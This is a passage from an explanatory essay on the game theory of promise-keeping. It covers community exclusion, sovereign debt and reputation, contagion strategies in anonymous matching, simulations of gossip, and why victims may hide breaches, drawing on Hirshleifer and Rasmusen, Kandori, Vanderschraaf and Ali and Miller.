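The exception works because the group controls something that is valuable even when nobody cooperates. The early farmer, by contrast, owns his field, and his neighbours can't take it from him by refusing to help. In the Covenant Game, a boycott leaves a party no worse off than an agreement in which both cheat. Driving a man away from a lake may take force, which would make it closer to enforcement than to a refusal to deal. Membership of a profession is perhaps a better example. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen mention the disbarring of lawyers, though courts usually back a bar's decision.

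The argument from the last round seems too strong as a prediction of what people do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments around 1950 in which neither tutored nor untutored subjects behaved as it implies. One explanation, which Hirshleifer and Rasmusen credit to Kreps and colleagues, is that if there is even a slight chance that the other player returns cooperation without calculating, it can be worth cooperating with him until shortly before the end to keep his cooperation. In practice, one member may know he is about to leave while the others don't, in which case only his promises are unsafe.

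### Other equilibria

An uncertain end stops the unravelling, but it doesn't guarantee cooperation. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* denies that uncertain end dates or infinite repetition satisfactorily solve the problem, and refers to the folk theorem. A folk theorem describes which average payoffs players can sustain in an equilibrium of an endlessly repeated game. Corollary 4 and Proposition 5 are folk theorems that pick out one equilibrium among a great many.

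Universal boycott is another, for the same reason as when the parties meet only once, and it persists however patient people are.

There are also equilibria in which people put up with some cheating. Suppose that, by custom, a landowner may break one promise in ten, with the occasions decided by a lottery whose results everyone can check afterwards. Everyone else always keeps their promises. With g at 1 and l at 2, the landowner averages 1.1 per dealing, more than he would get by always keeping his promises. A neighbour averages 0.7 when she deals with him, compared with 1 from anyone else. She still deals with him because the custom requires the others to boycott anyone who refuses, which would leave her with 0 from then on. By Vanderschraaf's Proposition 2, this arrangement is an equilibrium if there is a dealing in every round and everyone's δ is at least 0.65. Everyone is rational and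 knows the record, but the landowner's permitted breaches don't count against him.

The theorems therefore establish that a community can use exclusion to keep its members to their promises, but whether it will do so depends on what they expect of one another. In *The Invisible Foole*, Vanderschraaf illustrates this with players who choose once and for all between the Humean strategy and always cheating, and who expect m dealings in total. Two Humeans get m each. A Humean who meets a cheat loses l once and then stops performing, while the cheat gets 1 + g once. Two cheats get nothing. If m is greater than 1 + g, which is the earlier threshold in another form, each player does best to be a Humean if the other is one, and to cheat if the other cheats.

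The more dealings a player expects, the less confident she needs to be that the other player will choose the Humean strategy before she risks it herself. With g at 1 and l at 2, cooperation becomes possible once m, the number of dealings she expects, passes the threshold of 2. If she expects three dealings, she should choose the Humean strategy only if she thinks it more than two-thirds likely that the other player will. If she expects ten, a chance of one in five is enough.

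Experiments fit this pattern. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played the prisoner's dilemma, mostly in repeated games that ended at random. Cooperation rose with δ and fell with g and l. When g and l are both 0.5, cooperation can be an equilibrium once δ reaches one-third. The pooled data imply that, by their fifteenth repeated game, about 20 per cent of players would open by cooperating when δ is about 0.1, 50 per cent when it is 0.5, and 81 per cent when it is about 0.9. So at a δ of 0.5, about half the players would still open by defecting, even though cooperation can be an equilibrium. Inexperienced players responded less to δ. Over the same range, cooperation in people's first repeated game rose only from 49 to 62 per cent.

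Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only where it remains a good choice even for players who are very unsure what the other player will do. In these games, the same two people played each other throughout and saw each other's every move. The results are therefore evidence about how people weigh a gain now against later losses, and much weaker evidence about whether third parties would refuse to deal with someone who had cheated.

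The players in Vanderschraaf's example also choose without communicating, whereas people who make promises talk first. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derives a critical discount factor for players who can communicate before they choose their strategies. It gives different predictions from the usual thresholds, and Andres found it useful for predicting cooperation in laboratory experiments.

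## Why would others refuse a profitable deal with a known defector?

Suppose the early farmer has cheated one neighbour and the whole district knows it. He now offers another neighbour two days' work in return for one. If she thinks he will keep his word this time, she loses a day's labour by refusing. The threat of exclusion deters him from cheating only if he expects neighbours he hasn't cheated to refuse deals that might profit them.

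### Reasons to refuse

One reason to refuse a known defector is that he may cheat again. Suppose four farmers in five are reliable and break one promise in twenty, while the rest break every second promise. A farmer with no known record then has an 86 per cent chance of keeping a promise. After a single breach his chance falls to 63 per cent, because the unreliable minority commits most of the breaches. In the Covenant Game, a partner who stands to lose l = 2 should deal only with someone who is more than two-thirds likely to keep his promise, so one breach is enough to make her refuse. She refuses to protect herself, even if no rule requires it. But if she stands to lose only 1, a 50 per cent chance is enough and she should accept him. A defector can therefore overcome this kind of refusal if he can offer safer terms.

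She may also refuse to protect her own standing. Under the Humean strategy, she would lose her other partners if she dealt with him, even if he kept his word, and they are worth more to her than an extra day's work. However, this depends on the other farmers noticing whom she deals with and being willing to refuse an otherwise honest woman because of it.

Finally, the group may be better off without the defector. If people share what they produce, a member who does no work still takes a share. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen mention a harsher example from the nineteenth-century Albanian highlands, where clans had a duty to avenge wrongs to their members. A clan sometimes expelled a man whose recklessness had made him a liability, and by custom it was not responsible for what he did afterwards.

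A group that gains by losing a member has a reason to expel him even if it doesn't care about justice, but it may also expel people who have done nothing wrong. Rival sellers would usually be glad to see a competitor go, and Hirshleifer and Rasmusen point out that the difficulty in such markets is preventing unprovoked expulsion. They cite Reuben Kessel's study of medical societies that expelled doctors associated with price-cutting.

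### Expulsion that costs the group

It is harder to explain why a group would expel someone it could still use. In Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's parable of the hunting tribe, a powerfully built man named Uurguu stays home from the hunt. He argues that he has as much reason as anyone to hunt tomorrow, and that everyone will have more meat if the tribe keeps him. He is right that they would have more meat, but the tribe expels him anyway.

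In the model, each round consists of a vote followed by a hunt. Any member may blackball any other, and one blackball excludes a person for one round. Members follow a strategy called Banishment, in which they hunt in every round except the last and blackball anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. Violations include shirking, blackballing someone without cause, and failing to blackball someone who should have been. After sitting out the round, an outcast returns on the same terms as everyone else.

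A member who would like to spare Uurguu can't save him if at least two other members can vote, because they will blackball him whatever she does. Trying to save him would only get her expelled in the next round. The whole tribe would benefit from keeping a good hunter, but she alone would be punished for trying to keep him.

This depends on the last round, when the others lose nothing by expelling a shirker. Suppose a member loses X by hunting and Y by being expelled. If he shirks in the next-to-last round, he avoids losing X but loses Y one round later, so he has enough reason to hunt if the discounted loss, δY, is at least X. If X is 2 and Y is 3, a δ of two-thirds is enough. The same threat then works in each earlier round, back to the first.

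Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model applies only if the group can expel people, members prefer to belong even when everyone shirks, and each member's payoff when everyone shirks doesn't depend on the size of the group. Voting must also not reduce a member's payoff. Small departures from these conditions can change the result because, in the last round, members are exactly indifferent between expelling a shirker and sparing him. If they had to pay for his imprisonment, they would spare him, and cooperation would then break down in the earlier rounds too. If they could seize an expelled member's property, they might expel someone who had not shirked.

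The proposed remedy is "a little morality", a small satisfaction in expelling somebody who deserves it. This breaks the tie and also removes the equilibrium in which everyone shirks and nobody is willing to expel anyone. The satisfaction can be small because it only has to outweigh the slight inconvenience of voting, whereas a morality that made people hunt for its own sake would have to outweigh the whole temptation to stay at home. Altruism doesn't have the same effect, because a member who wishes everybody well, including shirkers, will be reluctant to blackball them.

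The same strategy can also sustain a bad custom. In one of Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's examples, six people play two rounds. They get 25 each in a round in which all follow the custom and 100 each in a round in which all abandon it. Anyone who abandons it alone in the first round gets 40 but then loses 150 when the others expel him. So they all follow the custom in the first round and abandon it in the second, and each ends up with 125 instead of 200. The custom might be a refusal to hire Black workers, which each employer follows for fear that the others will stop trading with him.

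The model gives less reason to expect a boycott to hold in communities that cannot vote. A single vote against a tribesman bars him from hunting with anyone, but in a district of farmers or a market of lenders, each possible partner decides alone whether to deal. A farmer who breaks the boycott can rescue the defector by herself, and she keeps her share of the profit instead of spreading it over the group. Such a boycott therefore depends much more on her fear of being cheated or of losing her own good name.

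### When admission is not an error

In the Covenant Game, a partner can know exactly how likely a promise-breaker is to keep his promise, a probability called p, and still benefit from dealing with him. Hobbes, by contrast, claimed that a society accepts a promise-breaker only because its members make an error, which in this game would mean overestimating p.

A known defector may be indispensable. If his partner would lose v by going without the agreement, she should deal with him when p is greater than (l − v)/(1 + l). With l at 2, the threshold is two-thirds if she would lose nothing without the agreement, and one-third if she would lose 1. If she would lose more than 2, she should deal with him however little she trusts him. A confederacy at war may be in this position with its best soldier. Groups do sometimes expel such people, though. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen observe that Athens ostracised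 some of its most dynamic leaders and that Amsterdam lost Spinoza by banishing him.

The parties may be able to make the deal safe. If the early farmer works in her field first, she risks nothing, and his character hardly matters. If he leaves a plough in her barn that is worth more to him than a day's labour, he no longer gains by cheating her. She can also inspect his work as he goes, or begin with an hour's help instead of a day's, to find out whether he performs before she risks much. If such precautions cut her possible loss from 2 to 0.25, she needs only a 20 per cent chance that he will perform. His record still puts him at a disadvantage, because he has to work first or do without his plough when an honest farmer would not.

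A known defector may also have many possible partners. Suppose twenty farmers could use his help and each is independently 90 per cent likely to refuse him. The chance that all twenty refuse is only 12 per cent. The farmer who accepts him gets the profit from the deal, but everyone in the district is harmed, because people who consider cheating now have less to fear. The boycotters therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. Each also has less reason to refuse if she expects somebody else to accept, since she would then lose the deal without excluding him.

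Finally, the agent or its incentives may have changed since the breach. A firm may have new owners, or a farmer who cheated because he was about to leave the district may have decided to stay. The old record is then weaker evidence of what the agent will do next. But every defector has a reason to claim that he has changed, so a sensible partner will look for a step that would be too expensive for an unreformed cheat, such as compensating the victim.

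These cases weaken Hobbes's argument more than a few lucky escapes would. His reply depends on a defector being unable to foresee his readmission, but a man can often foresee that his neighbours will need him, or that one of twenty will take his offer. If he can, he may reasonably count on readmission when he decides whether to cheat.

### Would a state repay if it could save instead?

Sovereign debt, the debt of national governments, is a good test of the argument because a lender has little legal recourse against a state that refuses to pay. Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe, in the Minneapolis Fed's *Quarterly Review* in 1997, note that creditors' governments used military invasions to collect debts in the nineteenth century but no longer do. They trace the standard explanation of why states repay to a 1981 article by Eaton and Gersovitz. It argued that states fear for their reputations and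 hence for their ability to borrow later, which is the same penalty Hume described.

Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, argued that this explanation fails and that, under fairly general conditions, lending to small countries must rest on direct sanctions, not on a country's reputation for repayment. Cole and Kehoe give a simple version of the argument. Every second year, a government can start a project that costs 1 and returns A a year later. With a discount factor of δ, a loan of 1 at the market interest rate becomes a debt of 1/δ after a year.

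If A is 1.5 and δ is 0.9, an honest government borrows 1, repays 1.11 and keeps 0.39 every two years. If it instead defaults once, when the repayment falls due, it keeps the whole 1.5. It spends 0.6 and deposits 0.9 in a foreign bank, where the deposit grows to 1 by the following year and pays for the next project without a loan. When that project returns 1.5, the government divides the money the same way. It therefore has 0.6 to spend every two years instead of 0.39, and it never needs to borrow again.

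This works at any discount factor below 1, so a more patient government has no more reason to repay. A more general version starts from the moment when the present value of the country's debt peaks. From then on, the country would on balance be paying its lenders, so it can default and use those payments to finance itself. Lenders who foresee this never make the first loan. In the earlier threshold for keeping a promise, u is above 1 because the excluded country does better than one in good standing.

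The argument depends on the foreign bank, which has no reason to turn the defaulter away. A depositor hands over its money first, so the bank does not risk being defaulted on, as a lender does. Even if every lender refused the defaulter, the defaulter would lose nothing as long as someone would still deal with it on terms that do not require trusting it.

A defaulter who deposits money with a bank has to trust the bank to repay it. Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, object that Bulow and Rogoff assume outside enforcement of promises made to the defaulter but not of promises made to the lenders. In their own model, nobody can force anyone to pay. A country with an unsteady income pays lenders in good years and receives payments from them in bad ones. If it defaults, the lenders stop dealing with it for a time. If a rival lender breaks this moratorium, the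 other lenders' strategies give the country a reason to cheat him, which Kletzer and Wright call "cheating the cheater".

They also argue that lenders can't credibly threaten to refuse a defaulter forever, since both sides would gain from a new arrangement. In their model, the moratorium ends as soon as the defaulter makes a payment large enough to give the lenders the gains from resuming lending. This threat deters default as effectively as permanent exclusion would, and the two sides cannot both gain by calling it off. Readmitting a defaulter after such a payment is part of the threat, so lenders who do it have not made a mistake.

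Cole and Kehoe accept that the bank can be trustworthy, and they agree that a record of repayment cannot support lending if credit is all the country stands to lose. They defend reputation on the grounds that states have many other dealings that depend on trust. A foreign oil company, for example, might break off talks over a drilling lease when it hears that the government has defaulted on its loans. If such dealings are valuable enough and go on indefinitely, the fear of losing them can support large debts without any direct sanction. The fear of losing a second set of loans would not deter default, because the country could default on both and save the money.

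This shows that reputation could support sovereign debt even under Bulow and Rogoff's assumption about savings, but whether it does depends on how oil companies and others respond to a default. They might reasonably expect a government that cheats bondholders to honour a lease that brings in revenue. Still, direct sanctions are not an obviously better explanation of why governments repay, because Kletzer and Wright cite historical work which found that creditors' governments were markedly reluctant to interfere with a defaulter's trade.

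Some defaults may not count as broken commitments. *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* proposes that lenders distinguish excusable default, caused by circumstances that both sides implicitly understood might prevent payment, from unjustifiable repudiation. A state loses its reputation only if it repudiates. A government that stops paying after its export earnings collapse might therefore borrow again soon, but that would be little evidence of how lenders treat governments that repudiate their debts.

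### How long do defaulting states stay out?

For a long time, most studies found that lenders soon stopped penalising countries that had defaulted. In *Sovereign Defaults*, Cruces and Trebesch (2013) argued that these studies had treated all defaults alike, whether creditors had lost a little or almost everything. They estimated the "haircut", the share of their claims that investors lost, in 180 debt restructurings by 68 countries between 1970 and 2010. The working paper of the same title (Cruces and Trebesch 2011) gives an average of 37 per cent.

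In the working paper, countries took a median of three years and a mean of 5.1 years after restructuring to regain some access to international credit. The average was 2.3 years where creditors lost less than 30 per cent and 6.1 years where they lost more. A country whose creditors lost more than 60 per cent was more likely than not to still be shut out of the market after ten years.

Larger haircuts were also associated with higher interest rates on later borrowing. In one of Cruces and Trebesch's main estimates, a 40 per cent haircut was associated with rates 2.7 percentage points higher in the first year after the restructuring and about 1.3 points higher in the fourth and fifth. On a new loan of $1 billion, that is $27 million in extra interest in the first year and about $13 million in each of the fourth and fifth. A 40 per cent haircut on $1 billion of old debt saves the government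 $400 million. The higher rate applies to all the country's later borrowing, but on these numbers it looks like a weak deterrent unless the country intends to borrow much more than it has written off.

Cruces and Trebesch caution that they did not identify what links haircuts to later borrowing conditions, and that it might be neither punishment nor reputation. A country in a deep slump may impose large losses on its creditors and also be a poor risk for years afterwards. They controlled for credit ratings, growth, debt and political risk, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

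Later evidence suggests that complete exclusion is much shorter than earlier work implied. *Beyond Market Exclusion* (Graf von Luckner and Horn, 2025) examines 54,881 loans and bonds through which 120 developing and emerging economies borrowed from private foreign creditors between 1970 and 2020. Earlier work had usually counted a country as back in the market only when its total debt to private creditors rose, which misses a country that borrows from one bank while repaying more to others. Graf von Luckner and Horn looked at each creditor separately and counted from the default itself. Their results depend heavily on what counts as a return to the market.

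| What counts as regaining access | Median time after default | Share of defaulters within one year |
|---|---|---|
| Total debt to private creditors rises | 36 months | 18% |
| Debt to at least one creditor rises | 9 months | 61% |
| Debt to at least one creditor more than doubles | 12 months | 52% |
| A creditor with no outstanding claim lends | 14 months | 45% |

The two methods give different results for Ecuador, which defaulted in 1999. By the older measure, it had no access to credit until 2005. But it kept borrowing throughout, and in 2003 and 2004 it took syndicated loans led by Deutsche Bank and BBVA for close to $100 million. More than three-quarters of defaulting states borrowed again before settling with the creditors they had failed to pay.

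Creditors sometimes lend to countries in trouble to rescue themselves. In the 1980s, banks that had lent heavily to Mexico and Argentina agreed to lend them billions more, matching the interest due, to prevent a suspension of payments. The banks had come to depend on these borrowers. But a creditor with no outstanding claim has no such reason to lend, and almost half of defaulters found such a lender within a year. So many professional lenders are unlikely to have missed the default.

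Even so, more than half of a defaulting country's private creditors never lent to it again. In the most detailed comparison, new credit was 53 per cent lower after a default. The fall reached about 90 per cent in the fourth year, and lending took more than a decade to recover fully. Graf von Luckner and Horn compared each creditor's lending to the defaulter with its lending to other countries in the same year, so a general shortage of money cannot explain the difference, though an economic crisis in the defaulting country might.

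The lenders who came in were disproportionately specialists in distressed borrowers. Brazil borrowed from creditors with fairly safe portfolios in the 1970s, lost them after its default in 1982, and did not regain its former standing until the early 2000s. Defaulters had much more trouble returning to bond markets than to bank lending, and more than half issued no new international bond for at least ten years. Scattered bondholders can't supervise a borrower closely, as banks can. Bond markets have also organised to exclude defaulters. In 1827, after Spain tried to list a new bond while still in default, the London Stock Exchange announced that it would not recognise dealings in new bonds of any foreign government that had failed to pay on earlier loans.

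Most lenders leave a defaulter for good, while a minority find terms on which lending is worth the risk. If the value of credit is roughly proportional to its volume, the average defaulter has a u of about 0.47, and the future borrowing at stake must be about twice as large to deter a state from defaulting as it would be if default cut off all its credit. Graf von Luckner and Horn find that standard models, which assume that a defaulter can borrow from nobody, cannot account for observed debts when exclusion is as short as they measured. They instead explain these debts by the slow loss and recovery of creditors.

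### Benefits that nobody can withhold

Lenders can turn away a defaulter, a district can keep a cheat out of its labour exchange, and merchants can refuse to trade with him or share price information. But some of the most valuable things people produce together reach everyone in the area, whether or not they helped.

Suppose ten farmers promise to spend a day each on a levee that protects their valley from floods. Each day's work costs the worker 1 and reduces every farmer's expected losses by 0.3, so it is worth 3 to the valley but only 0.3 to the worker. A farmer who stays at home while the others work gains 0.7. If the others refuse to let him work on the levee next year, they save him another day's labour and lose 0.3 each, while their work still protects his field. They could all stop working, but then the farmers who kept their promise would be flooded too.

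Exclusion can deter him only if his neighbours can withhold something else he wants. If he also exchanges harvest labour with them and gains 2 a year from it, they can shut him out of the exchange, and he will lose more than he saved. Cole and Kehoe answer Bulow and Rogoff in the same way, with a state that loses a drilling lease when it defaults on its loans. Similarly, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's tribe can't withhold the shared meat from a shirker while he remains a member, so it deprives him of the lake.

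A link of this kind works only if the other benefit is large enough and the people who provide it are willing to give up the defector's help. A farmer who brings in his own harvest, or a rich one who hires labourers from outside the valley, can neglect the levee every year without losing any help he needs. His neighbours might try to withhold flood warnings from him, but he could tell a flood was coming by watching them move their cattle to higher ground.

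## How does news of a breach reach the next partner?

So far we have assumed that either the whole district knows what the early farmer did, or everyone learns of it from a public report with probability q. But he left his neighbour's corn standing on a single morning, and she may be the only witness. Whether the other farmers hear of the breach depends on whether people in the district recognise one another and talk, whether the victim gains anything by telling them, and whether anybody keeps a record.

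### When nobody knows who cheated

Suppose people play the prisoner's dilemma with a random partner in every round and can't opt out. Each person sees what their partner does but never learns who it was. Nobody in this community has a record, but people can still have a reason to cooperate.

*Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) describes a strategy that the economist Michihiro Kandori proposed for this setting in 1992. Everyone begins by cooperating, but anyone who cheats or is cheated then cheats every later partner. Cheating therefore spreads from one breach through the community, and the person who started it eventually meets partners who cheat her too. If everyone is patient enough, nobody gains by cheating first.

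In a community of four, Ann cheats Bob. They have a one-in-three chance of meeting again in the next round, in which case the cheating doesn't spread that round. Otherwise each of them cheats one of the other two, Carol and Dan, and from then on all four cheat. With g at 1, Ann gets 2 from Bob, another 2 from Carol or Dan, and nothing afterwards. If she had performed, she would have kept getting 1 every round. She does better to perform if her δ is at least 0.69, whereas 0.50 would be enough if all three learned of her breach at once and refused her. Members of larger communities need more patience, because the number of people cheating can at most double each round. Among a thousand people, the cheating takes at least nine rounds after Ann's breach to reach everyone.

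Contagion differs from exclusion because it harms everybody. If Ann's neighbours excluded her, Bob, Carol and Dan would go on dealing with one another, and only she would lose. Under contagion Ann loses least, because she profited from cheating before cooperation collapsed. Bob commits a breach himself when he cheats Carol, who has done nothing wrong and would have kept her side of the deal. Ann's reason not to cheat is that she would ruin a community she benefits from. Vanderschraaf's Invisible Foole faces the same kind of threat when his victims lose patience with everybody.

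Bob also might not carry out the threat. In a large community, he may think that only he and the person who cheated him are infected, and that his next partner is therefore almost certainly honest. If he cheats her, he gains g but creates another cheat, whom he or his later partners may meet. If he is patient, he may prefer to perform and slow the infection down. Kandori addressed this by requiring l, the loss from performing with a cheat, to be large enough that Bob won't risk performing. Pei points out that l has to become implausibly large as the community grows, and that a single defection still destroys all cooperation.

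Glenn Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) shows that contagion need not be so fragile. In one version, everyone sees the same random number at the end of each round, and if it is high enough they all return to cooperating. The chance of an amnesty makes people less afraid to start cheating, but it also gives Bob less reason to slow the spread. Ellison showed that if people are patient enough, some chance of amnesty balances the two effects whatever g and l are. It makes people only just willing to cooperate while nobody cheats. Once others are cheating, Bob prefers to join them, because they would have infected some of his victims anyway and he therefore does less additional harm.

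Very patient people can do without the random number by treating rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on as one game, rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on as another, and keeping each infection within the game where it began. With a δ of 0.99, the next round of the same game is worth about 0.90 as much as the present one, which softens the punishment much as an amnesty does.

In Ellison's version with amnesties, cooperation survives small, independent mistakes. Pei contrasts such mistakes with a few people who always cheat. After an amnesty, someone who has met several cheats may conclude that the community is full of them and see no point in cooperating again.

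Contagion also requires victims who gain by spreading it. If a seller delivers poor goods, the buyer can respond only by refusing later sellers, and she gains nothing by refusing an honest one. Pei shows that Kandori's strategy fails in this game. He describes a more elaborate arrangement by Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in which buyers delay the punishment until they expect so many others to be affected that their own refusals make little difference. This arrangement requires a large community, very patient people and a shared timetable. In the Covenant Game, victims who could only boycott would have the same reason not to start.

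*Sustaining Cooperation*, by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, associates exclusion with small groups whose members can accurately observe one another, and contagion with large groups that have less information. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) also shows that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, that is revised systematically. But this assumes that somebody revises the labels correctly, and people who learn about each other from gossip may not manage that.

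### Gossip and false accusations

In *Covenants and reputations*, Vanderschraaf removes the public marker of guilt and lets agents rely on their own experience and on what their partners tell them. He could not prove theorems for this case like those he proved for public information, so he simulated the community, starting from a model by Gaylord and D'Andria.

The agents occupy 70 per cent of the cells in a 50-by-50 grid whose edges wrap around. In each round an agent faces a random direction. If the cell in front is empty, the agent moves into it. If it contains an agent facing back, the two play the Covenant Game, with g and c set to 1 and l set to 2. An agent therefore plays in roughly one round in six, or nearly 90 times over 500 rounds.

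Half the agents are Humeans and half are Fooles. A Humean keeps a covenant unless the other party is on its blacklist, and it adds anyone who cheats it to that list. Two parties who enter a covenant also exchange blacklists. In the original model, a Foole cheats anyone who has not cheated it before, and never lies about anyone. News of these Fooles spreads quickly, and after 500 rounds they have done much worse than the Humeans.

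Vanderschraaf then gave the Fooles a subtler strategy, in which they cheat only a third of the time, at random, and put the Humeans they cheat on their own blacklists. Suppose a Foole cheats Bob and later keeps a covenant with Carol, who copies the Foole's list. When Carol meets Bob, she refuses to deal with him. Because people exchange lists only when they enter a covenant, she never sees that the Foole is on Bob's list. The Fooles had a higher average accumulated payoff than the Humeans in each of the 500 rounds.

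The table gives results from further runs on the same grid. The first row covers 500 rounds and the others 1,000.

| What Fooles do | Share of Fooles | Who does better on average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cheat, never lie | 50% | Humeans |
| Always cheat, never lie | 95% | Fooles |
| Cheat a third of the time and lie | 25% | Fooles at first, then Humeans |
| Cheat a third of the time and lie | 50% | Fooles throughout |
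| Cheat a third of the time and lie | 75% | Fooles, while Humeans lose more and more |
| Cheat three-quarters of the time and lie | 50% | Fooles until about round 600, then Humeans by a little |
| Cheat three-quarters of the time and lie | 90% | Fooles, by a growing margin |

Gossip protects the Humeans best when they are in the majority. Hobbes assumed that the Foole lives among people who keep covenants, and the run with 25 per cent Fooles supports him under that condition. Even there, though, the Fooles benefit from cheating for a while. They also seemed to gain a larger advantage when Vanderschraaf made the grid emptier, perhaps because agents who meet less often have fewer chances to warn each other.

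These simulations don't isolate the effect of lying. The subtler Fooles lie, but they also cheat less often, and Vanderschraaf doesn't report a run in which they cheat a third of the time but tell the truth. Some of their success may come from looking honest to two partners out of three. The Humeans also believe every name on every list, without considering whether the accuser might have cheated the person he accuses. A Humean who waited for two independent accusations might do better against liars, though she would be slower to refuse real cheats.

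Vanderschraaf acknowledges that such experiments explore very little of the problem. Real people can forgive, switch strategies, move away or die, but his agents do not. His abstract concludes that reputation cannot effectively deter breaches in a community of this kind. The runs support only a weaker claim, that private gossip can fail to make honesty advantageous and that whether it succeeds depends on how many cheats there are and how they behave.

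### Why everyone must know that everyone knows

Suppose gossip is truthful but slow. Bob has heard that Ann is a cheat and refuses her. Carol hasn't heard, so she thinks Bob has refused an innocent woman, which is an offence under the Humean strategy. If she then refuses Bob, Dan, who knows about Ann, will think Carol has wronged Bob. Bob, Carol and Dan end up boycotting one another even though all three are trying to follow the same rule.

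It would not be enough for each of them to learn separately that Ann is guilty. If Bob doesn't know that Carol knows, he may still deal with Ann to protect his own name. In the variant where refusing an innocent party is no offence, Bob can safely refuse. But if Carol deals with Ann without knowing she is guilty, people who do know may think Carol knowingly dealt with a cheat.

The Humean strategy therefore needs common knowledge of who is in good standing. This can come from a public event, which cannot happen without everybody knowing that it has happened. If a minister announces from the pulpit that Ann broke her promise, Bob knows that Carol heard it and that she saw him hear it. If the minister instead tells each parishioner in private, each knows about Ann but not whether the others know. Vanderschraaf suggests that a clan that meets regularly, a church with truthful ministers or a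 society with a reliable broadcasting network could make such public announcements.

He also uses this to reconcile Hobbes's reply to the Foole with the case for civil society. Hobbes says that people in the state of nature have no letters or navigation, so they have no way to spread news of a breach. They may need a civil society to spread it, but perhaps only one that publicizes who has cheated, without a sovereign to punish the cheaters.

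### Why a victim might keep quiet

Bob could also know who cheated him, be able to prove it, and still say nothing. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, explain why using a model community of three people: Ann, Bob and Carol. Each pair meets at random times, and the third person doesn't see when they meet or what happens. When two people meet, they can first tell each other about earlier dealings. They may leave things out but cannot invent anything. Then each decides how much effort to put in.

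If both partners put in effort a, each gains a. If one shirks while the other works, the shirker gains a + a². Greater effort by both therefore brings each partner more, but the extra gain from shirking, a², grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Suppose all future meetings with one partner are together worth as much as one meeting today.

If Ann cheats Bob and only Bob refuses her afterwards, she gains a² now and loses a later, so the two can sustain an effort a of at most 1. If Carol always learned of the breach too, Ann would lose 2a, and the limit would rise to 2. If Carol learns of it only from Bob, Ann may meet Carol first and cheat her too. Provided Bob tells the truth, the limit is then 1.25, which is still above the two-party limit.

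But suppose Ann, Bob and Carol have been working at an effort level of 1.25 when Ann cheats Bob, and Bob then meets Carol, who hasn't heard about it. If he tells her, both will refuse to work with Ann for good. Bob and Carol then have only each other to lose, so each can trust the other to put in an effort of at most 1. Bob gets 1 today and future meetings worth another 1, for a total of 2. If he says nothing, Carol works at 1.25 and he can shirk, earning 1.25 + 1.25², or about 2.81. Bob therefore does better by hiding what Ann did and cheating Carol.

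Telling the truth is at least as good for Bob only if the usual effort is no more than 1, which he and Carol could sustain without Ann. Ali and Miller prove the same for larger communities. If everyone excludes cheats permanently and goes on cooperating with the innocent, nobody can expect more than they would get if each pair relied only on its own threat to stop dealing. Bob is willing to see Ann punished, but he had been trustworthy towards Carol partly because he had Ann's cooperation to lose as well. Once Ann is permanently excluded, he no longer has that to lose, so he would rather exploit Carol's trust than tell her about the breach and give her reason to trust him less.

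The theorem assumes victims care only about their own payoffs, though real victims often complain because they are angry. However, the "little morality" that Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's tribe needs would not be enough here, because their voters only had to break a tie, while Bob gives up 0.81 by being honest.

Ali and Miller's remedy is to forgive Ann eventually, so that Bob still has her future cooperation to lose. Cheating Carol would delay that cooperation, because Bob would then have to wait to be forgiven himself. He therefore has more reason to tell Carol the truth and go on working with her. Temporary exclusion is a weaker threat against Ann than permanent exclusion would be if everybody reported honestly, but it is more useful when permanent exclusion would leave nobody willing to report.

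With the same value of future meetings, four people are enough to prove that temporary exclusion beats permanent exclusion. In this equilibrium, each offender returns at a separate random time, whereas Ellison's amnesty forgives everyone at once. Ali and Miller show that their equilibrium would lose its advantage if it did the same, because Bob could then cheat Carol and return to good standing at the same moment as Ann, missing none of Ann's renewed cooperation.

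Permanent exclusion can work if everybody can see who met whom and when. Carol then knows that Bob has dealt with Ann, and if he won't show her what happened, she can assume the worst. Ali and Miller mention that people could make this known themselves by signing and dating a document before each dealing and sending it to a public repository. But they must also be able to prove how the dealing went, because otherwise Ann and Bob would both prefer to say that it went well.

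### When only one side can cheat

Bob gains from staying silent because he can go on to cheat Carol. A victim who cannot cheat anyone has no such reason to keep quiet. In Ali and Miller (2020), *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, buyers and sellers meet at random to trade, and also meet others on their own side of the market to exchange news. If buyer and seller act at the same time, the seller can cheat by delivering poor goods and the buyer by underpaying. As before, permanent exclusion then does no better than two-party enforcement.

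The result changes if the buyer pays first. If he pays too little, the seller withholds the goods, so the buyer gains nothing by cheating. Sellers don't need to know whether he has other relationships to lose, and what he says about one seller doesn't affect how another treats him. He is therefore willing to tell the truth, even when he can't prove it. Ali and Miller show that permanent exclusion can then support as much trade as if everyone were forced to report honestly.

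A seller can be trusted with much higher production costs if a cheated buyer warns others. Suppose again that future meetings with one partner are worth as much as one meeting today. If both sides can cheat, the seller can be trusted only when producing the goods costs at most a quarter of what they are worth to the buyer. If the buyer pays first but warns nobody when cheated, the limit is a half. If he warns nine other buyers and the news reaches them at once, the limit rises to ten-elevenths. Slower news lowers that limit because the seller has time to cheat some of the other buyers before they hear.

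Lending has this structure because the lender hands over the money first, and then only the borrower can cheat. Ali and Miller think this helps explain why lenders commonly share information about borrowers. They also cite research on eBay, where both buyers and sellers could cheat before users could pay through PayPal. That research found that having buyers and sellers rate each other did not produce reliable reviews. On Airbnb, an owner can misdescribe a flat and a guest can damage it, so each may have a reason not to report the other.

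The late farmer is like the buyer who pays first. If she doesn't help her neighbour today, he can refuse to help her tomorrow, so she gains nothing by cheating him and has no strategic reason to hide his breach. This may not hold if the crops ripen in a different order each year, since she could then sometimes take his help first and not return it.

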